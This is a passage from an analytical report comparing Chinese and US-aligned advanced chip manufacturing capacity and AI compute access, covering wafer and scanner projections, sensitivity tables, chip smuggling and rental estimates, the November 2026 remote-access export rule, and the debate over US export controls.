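At the 5 nm class, the ratio depends mostly on when N+4 arrives. In the table, N+4's assumed share of China's advanced wafers is 10 percent at the end of 2029, 30 percent a year later and 50 percent in 2031. That would give China 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2031, against 1.36 million for the US-aligned producers.

A one-year delay to N+4 would raise the 2031 ratio from 17 to 28, and a two-year delay would raise it to 85. Neither delay would change the ratio at the 7 nm class if the same fabs kept making N+3 wafers.

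A shortage of ASML's newer immersion scanners could also hold back N+4. China probably has at most 45 of them, enough for about 84,000 wafers a month if they are used only for N+4. The 80,000 projected for 2031 would use nearly all of that capacity, so growth beyond it would require using older scanners for some of the most precise work.

### Other published projections

Goldman Sachs's long-range forecast is more optimistic about China than the middle path. The bank expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity each year from 2026 through 2031, then 20,000 a year after that, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*.

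Goldman Sachs expects China's supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46 percent a year until 2035, cutting the shortfall from 92 to 34 percent of demand, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). The forecast's starting point is hard to interpret, because growth at that rate to 410,000 wafers a month in 2035 implies only about 9,000 in 2025, when SemiAnalysis thought SMIC had capacity for 45,000.

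Goldman Sachs may have reduced supply to allow for yield, since 23 percent of 45,000 is about 10,000. In that case, its figure of 410,000 wafers a month would require about 547,000 of installed capacity at a 75 percent yield. The earlier table of Chinese capacity treated the bank's figure as installed capacity, so the table would be too low, and its central estimate for 2031 would rise from 155,000 to about 180,000.

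The bank may instead have counted actual output without adjusting for yield. A figure of about 9,000 for 2025 fits Nikkei Asia's report of fewer than 20,000 in early 2026. SMIC's additions would then bring its total to between 270,000 and 390,000 by 2035, leaving the rest for Hua Hong and Huawei's fabs.

On either reading, SMIC alone would reach between 190,000 and 345,000 wafers a month at the end of 2031, and the US-aligned lead would be between 4.5 and 8.2 times. SMIC would have to invest much more to do this. At roughly $200 million for each 1,000 wafers a month, adding 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of capacity each year would cost $6 billion to $10 billion a year, while SMIC has been spending about $5.9 billion a year on all its fabs. The middle path would cost $4 billion a year, which SMIC could afford without increasing its spending as much.

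Other forecasts are less useful for this comparison because they count different things:

- The consulting firm McKinsey expects the world's wafer volumes to grow by about 7 percent a year to 2030, according to 李, in *麦肯锡上调2030年半导体预测44%至2.3万亿美元，出货量几乎没变、全靠DRAM涨6倍*. This covers all nodes. If US-aligned advanced capacity grew only that fast, it would reach 1.35 million wafers a month in 2031 and the middle ratio would be 8.4.
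- The market research company Yole expects China to have 30 percent of the world's foundry capacity by 2030, up from 21 percent in 2024, according to SemiMedia. The rest of the world would then lead by only 2.3 to 1, but this too includes older chips.
- Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to provide 76 percent of the country's AI processors by 2030, compared with 33 percent in 2024, as Index.vn reports. A high share of a market with limited access to foreign chips could still mean a small number of chips.

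Morgan Stanley also expects China's foundry capacity to meet "core sovereignty needs" around 2028, according to *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*. Goldman Sachs's growth rates imply that Chinese fabs will supply only 14 percent of the country's demand for advanced wafers that year. Both could be right if core needs are much smaller than total demand or include older chips.

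Chinese industry leaders want the country to make 80 percent of the chips it uses by 2030. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) attributes the goal to 13 company executives. The goal appears to cover chips in general, so China could get close to 80 percent by making more older-generation chips while still importing many advanced ones.

### Whether China's scanners could support the high path

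China probably could not produce 600,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030 with its present scanners unless it took some away from making memory or older chips. It might have enough scanners if it could keep importing them.

China should have about 325 immersion scanners at the end of 2026. If it loses 5 percent of its machines each year, about 265 of those will remain at the end of 2030. Memory and older processors could need around 150 of them by then, because CXMT is growing. The table shows how many advanced wafers the remaining scanners could print at 60 percent of their rated speed.

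| Imports after 2026 | Scanners left for advanced chips | Wafers per month at 34 passes | Wafers per month at 58 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 370,000 | 215,000 |
| 65 a year | 356 | 1,140,000 | 665,000 |

*A 7 nm-class wafer takes about 34 passes and a 5 nm-class wafer about 58.*

Without imports, China would reach 600,000 only if every wafer used a 7 nm-class process and the scanners ran at nearly their full rated speed, which fabs rarely achieve. SMIC may already be pushing its machines hard, since American Affairs reports that the company has faced pressure to stretch its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs.

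Even with imports, China would struggle to meet this target and expand memory just as fast. Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese AI chips in 2030 assumed 2 million memory wafers a month. If each wafer needs 15 to 20 immersion passes, that output would take about 280 to 370 scanners, leaving too few for 600,000 advanced processor wafers. So a forecast that combines the most optimistic figures for processors and memory may count some scanners twice.

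The high path would face other obstacles besides scanners. It has China adding 270,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2030 alone, nearly three times the annual growth assumed for TSMC. Building the extra 500,000 over three years would cost about $100 billion, or $33 billion a year, which is 40 percent of what Goldman Sachs expects China's entire chip industry to spend in 2030.

The target also looks high compared with China's needs. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies demand for about 280,000 advanced wafers a month in 2030, less than half the target. If that figure assumes near-perfect yields, the two numbers are closer, because 600,000 wafers with a 50 percent yield would provide as many good dies as 300,000 perfect ones. But Nikkei Asia's sources thought even a drastic increase in output was unlikely to meet all local demand.

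The high path is best read as an upper limit. But even if China reached only half of the 2030 target, it would have capacity for 300,000 wafers a month, slightly more than twice the 140,000 on the middle path.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the middle path in 2031 and changes one input in each row. Most rows use the ratio of wafers. Yield affects only the number of working dies, and the split between AI and phone chips affects only the number of wafers used for AI, so those two rows have different starting ratios.

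| Input | Change tested | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner imports | China imports none after 2026 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Domestic DUV | China gets 20 usable scanners of its own | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Delay in Taiwan | TSMC's expansion falls a year behind | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Domestic EUV | China has five machines as productive as ASML's | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Yield | SMIC stays at 0.26 defects per cm² | 13 (working dies) | 21 |
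| Disruption in Taiwan | All of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stop | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Servicing | China loses half its scanners every year from late 2027 | 9.8 | 24 |
| AI and phone chips | AI's share of Chinese advanced wafers rises from 10 to 50 percent | 24 (AI wafers) | 4.9 |

*Inputs in order of their effect, from smallest to largest.*

Scanner imports and domestic DUV machines do not change the capacity ratio by themselves. A delay at TSMC or an early EUV machine changes it by 6 or 7 percent, and poor yields change it by about 60 percent. A shutdown of Taiwan's fabs or a rapid loss of scanners changes it by more than a factor of two. Moving production from phone chips to AI chips changes the AI ratio by a factor of five.

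On the middle path, China needs about 50 scanners in 2031 if all the wafers are 7 nm class, or 68 if half use N+4. Its existing fleet is much larger. A ban that also covered etching, deposition and inspection tools would matter more. If it stopped China's capacity growth at the end of 2028, at 100,000 wafers a month, the ratio in 2031 would be 16. Chinese toolmakers could soften the effect. TrendForce reports that one of them, AMEC, has unveiled equipment for making processors at 5 nm and below.

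A servicing ban wouldn't change the ratio if China lost only 20 percent of its scanners a year. If it lost half each year, as in the table, its capacity would fall to about 65,000 wafers a month. Twenty Chinese scanners processing 100 wafers an hour could then add 39,000 wafers a month and bring the ratio down from 24 to 15. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese chip executives and academics have proposed a trial 7 nm line that uses only domestic equipment, but that would still be far short of having 20 reliable scanners.

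An early EUV breakthrough would narrow the gap only slightly by 2031 because China would have so few machines. Five machines with the output Patel estimates for ASML's would add 12,500 wafers a month, while five with the weaker light source developed in Harbin might add only 2,000. Even the faster machines would reduce the 5 nm-class ratio only from 17 to 15.

Poor yields would hurt China most in large AI chips. The US-aligned lead in working 800 mm² dies in 2031 would be about 17 to 1 if SMIC's defect density fell to 0.14, and 45 to 1 if it stayed at 0.26. Losing foreign servicing could reduce both yields and wafer output, so the two effects could multiply.

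A delay in Taiwan would reduce US-aligned capacity far less than the loss of its fabs. If TSMC adds about 100,000 wafers a month of capacity each year, as assumed here, a one-year delay would reduce the total by only that much. Losing every Taiwanese fab would leave about 690,000 US-aligned wafers a month in 2031, assuming TSMC has 170,000 abroad by then. China would still have less than a quarter of that. A war over Taiwan would probably also cut off China's foreign parts and servicing, so the ratio might later rise again.

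The largest effect in the table comes from China using more of its advanced wafers for AI, but a shortage of HBM would make this the hardest change for China to achieve. The starting ratio of 24 assumes that AI takes a quarter of US-aligned wafers and a tenth of China's. Patel and colleagues think SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. But Huawei currently needs about nine HBM wafers for every processor wafer. If China used half of its 160,000 advanced wafers a month for AI, it would need about 720,000 HBM wafers a month at today's yields. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to have capacity for 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

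## What the ratio means for AI development in China and the United States

Chinese companies had access to about a seventh of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although Huawei made only about a twentieth of the AI compute produced that year. Imported chips, smuggled chips and rented data centres supplied most of the difference. The two countries' AI developers are therefore closer today than the manufacturing gap suggests. That gap will matter more if China loses its foreign supply, and in November 2026 the United States moved to restrict the largest part of that supply.

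### Production, stock and access

A country's yearly production of AI chips is only one source of its compute. Its stock also includes imports and chips from earlier years, and its developers can rent compute abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source separately, counting chips up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
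| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backward from the compute China's AI companies seem to need and also reached 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the second method involved a lot of guesswork, and its author accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

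Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, which allows a rough comparison of the three quantities.

| Measure | China | Rest of the world | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in 2025 (Huawei only for China) | 0.53 million | about 9.5 million | 18 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 18.2 million | 10 |
| Access at the end of 2025 | 2.8 million | 17.2 million | 6 |

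*Compute in H100-equivalents.*

The rest of the world includes more than the United States, but Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own 71 percent of global AI compute.

The gap in access has probably widened during 2026. On the earlier estimates, US-aligned chip designers will produce 34 million to 44 million H100-equivalents this year, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million. If China got no other chips, the access ratio would rise from 6 to between 13 and 16. To keep the ratio at 6, Chinese companies would have needed another 4 million to 5 million H100-equivalents from abroad.

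### Licensed and smuggled chips

Until January 2026, the policy of BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was to refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $25,000 each, those sales come to about 96,000 chips. Colette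 Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

Beijing has also been holding back imports. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had withheld approval. Those chips would provide about two-thirds as much compute as the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. Nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive after that. Revenue of $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is also only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either the count is too high or Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of these chips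 as sales to China.

Estimates of smuggled chips vary even more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is nearly 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells. Public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

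Smuggling is significant for China but small by American standards. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about as much as one American AI company, xAI, had at the end of 2025.

### Rented compute and the November rule

Chinese companies have been able to rent chips that they can't buy. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the contract provides about 37,500 H100-equivalents. Many customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years.

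Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents. King (2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The upper figure is everything that cloud companies had available to rent after supplying the leading American AI developers, so China must rent far less than that. King thinks the low end is more likely, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million.

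Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required companies to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to firms with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure of chip speed. Data centres that share work over a network count as one data centre. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, which puts the threshold at about 760 H100s.

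The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department thinks carry a higher risk of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. If all of them dropped their Chinese customers, China would have access only to its domestic stock. On that basis, the ratio at the end of 2025 would have been 10 instead of 6. Some operators might prefer to keep a long contract with a Chinese customer and give up new American chips.

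The rule could affect future growth even more than current use. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for one large smuggling case imply a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025. At that price, the lost sales would equal 2.5 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, at least twice what all Chinese designers will make in 2026. Some of those chips would have served non-Chinese customers, so this is an upper estimate of China's loss.

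### What a large gap would limit

The ratio would most directly affect how many large training runs a country could carry out at once. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. If a frontier run takes a cluster of that size and every chip were used for training, China's stock at the end of 2025 could have supported six runs at a time and the rest of the world's about 66.

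Frontier training runs have also been growing by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If the number of chips needed for a run grew at the same pace, the equivalent cluster at the end of 2026 would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. China's stock, including this year's domestic production, could support only two such clusters, compared with roughly 50 elsewhere. Both numbers would be lower in practice because companies use many of their chips to serve customers.

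Research depends on compute in the same way. Developers test ideas on smaller models before committing to a large training run, so a company with fewer chips has to run fewer tests, run smaller ones or wait longer for results. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* makes this point about Chinese companies that can't rent enough systems. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, according to McGuire.

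Compute also limits how many people or AI agents can use a finished model. With a sixth of the chips, a country can run about a sixth as many copies of the same model at the same speed. This limit could matter as much as the limit on training if companies come to rely on large numbers of agents for software development or research.

However, H100-equivalents probably understate China's capacity to run models for users. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which are slow at arithmetic but have very fast memory. ChinaTalk counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents but says that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for running models would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

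### What it would leave open

A large national gap doesn't rule out one very large Chinese training run. If the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong exist and one company received them all, it could build a cluster more than twice the size of Colossus in 2025. But *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes an industry whose compute is split among dozens of developers, which makes it harder to assemble enough chips in one place. Beijing could order companies to pool their chips, but other developers would then have less compute for their own work.

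Distance should not be a major obstacle to Chinese companies training large models on compute rented abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries, but that delay hardly affects a run inside a single data centre.

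Better software can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency improvements that Chinese developers have published. American companies can use the same improvements on many more chips. The improvements therefore help China do more with its compute but don't necessarily narrow the gap.

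China also has plentiful electricity, and McGuire thinks it equals or surpasses the United States in this area. That makes it easier to run Huawei's less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. A power shortage in the United States could leave new chips idle, which would make the gap in usable compute smaller than the gap in chips sold.

The ratio is a poor guide to military uses that need few chips. A program that used 1,000 H100s to analyse satellite images with a trained model would need less than 0.1% of the compute already in China. Controls on chip numbers could slow a very large military AI project but are unlikely to stop a small one.

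### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the compute ratios would suggest. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

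These delays are shorter than a large compute gap alone would produce. If capability depended only on training compute, and the compute in leading runs grew 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a sixth as much compute as the leader would be about 15 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 19 months behind. A delay of three to seven months would correspond to a compute disadvantage of only 1.4 to 2.3 times.

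One reason is that most American compute doesn't go to the leading AI developers. King's figures imply that these developers were using about 5 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents held by American cloud providers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) also finds that they use less than half of the world's total. A Chinese developer competes with individual companies that each use only part of the American stock.

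Foreign chips also help explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is small. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The small gap is therefore poor evidence that SMIC's wafers are enough for China to keep up.

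The comparison covers only public models, and American companies may have better unreleased ones. Benchmarks also don't measure how many users a company can serve. Developers built today's models with chips they obtained months or years ago, so the much wider production gap of 2026 may not have had its full effect yet.

Compute still seems to matter within China, where developers with more of it make better models, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*. If the November rule works and Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, that would be good evidence that foreign compute had been keeping them close. If they stay three months behind, software and the concentration of chips in a few companies probably matter more than China's total compute.

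### The policy dispute

McGuire argues that the United States should keep the controls because compute is the only major input to AI in which it clearly leads. Selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could make by itself until 2028 or 2029. Exports on that scale didn't happen. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the change in export rules would cut the performance gap between controlled and exportable chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

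For McGuire to be right, a lead in compute has to become a lasting lead in AI, and the controls have to cover renting and smuggling as well as sales. The small gap between models is so far evidence against the first condition. The second was far from being met before November, given the roughly one million H100-equivalents rented abroad. McGuire also thought Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's chips was probably a negotiating tactic, but Beijing was still restricting them nearly a year later. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. If so, American sales policy matters less than McGuire assumed, because Beijing would limit imports anyway.

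Blablová and Rahman claim more narrowly that China won't lead in compute this decade. They expected manufacturing and immature software to hold it back unless the controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems in record time. Their forecast has held up well. They thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth within a generation if the trend continued, but the Ascend 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. Their claim depends on manufacturing or software remaining a bottleneck until 2030. It could hold even if Chinese models are good, and they expected China to keep training frontier models at a higher cost.

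Opponents of the controls, like critics of the MATCH Act, argue that the controls push Chinese fabs towards domestic tools. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) projects that by 2028 half of the tools in every new Chinese fab could be domestic, even without state support. This counts against the controls only if they caused most of the shift and the domestic tools soon become good enough for advanced chips. The article may be too optimistic on timing, since it projected that China's advanced capacity could approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about twice the central estimate of 45,000.

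China seems very unlikely to overtake the United States in the early 2030s by mastering EUV, unless a disaster in Taiwan removes much of the US-aligned capacity. It would need commercial EUV machines well before the late 2030s, the earliest period in the AI Futures Project's forecast. Matching the US-aligned capacity projected for 2031 at the 5 nm class would take roughly 400 to 540 machines as productive as ASML's, and ASML needed about nine years to sell around 365. China would also have to catch up in memory and software while TSMC and its rivals kept expanding.

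Whether the controls make sense depends a great deal on when the most important AI advances come. If they come before about 2030, limiting China's chips now could be worthwhile despite a stronger Chinese tool industry later. If they come in the late 2030s, the same controls might slow China during the less important years and leave it better able to compete in the more important ones. Chip and cloud restrictions can also work against each other. Cutting off rented compute widens the gap at once, but it gives Chinese developers a much stronger reason to make Huawei's chips and software usable.
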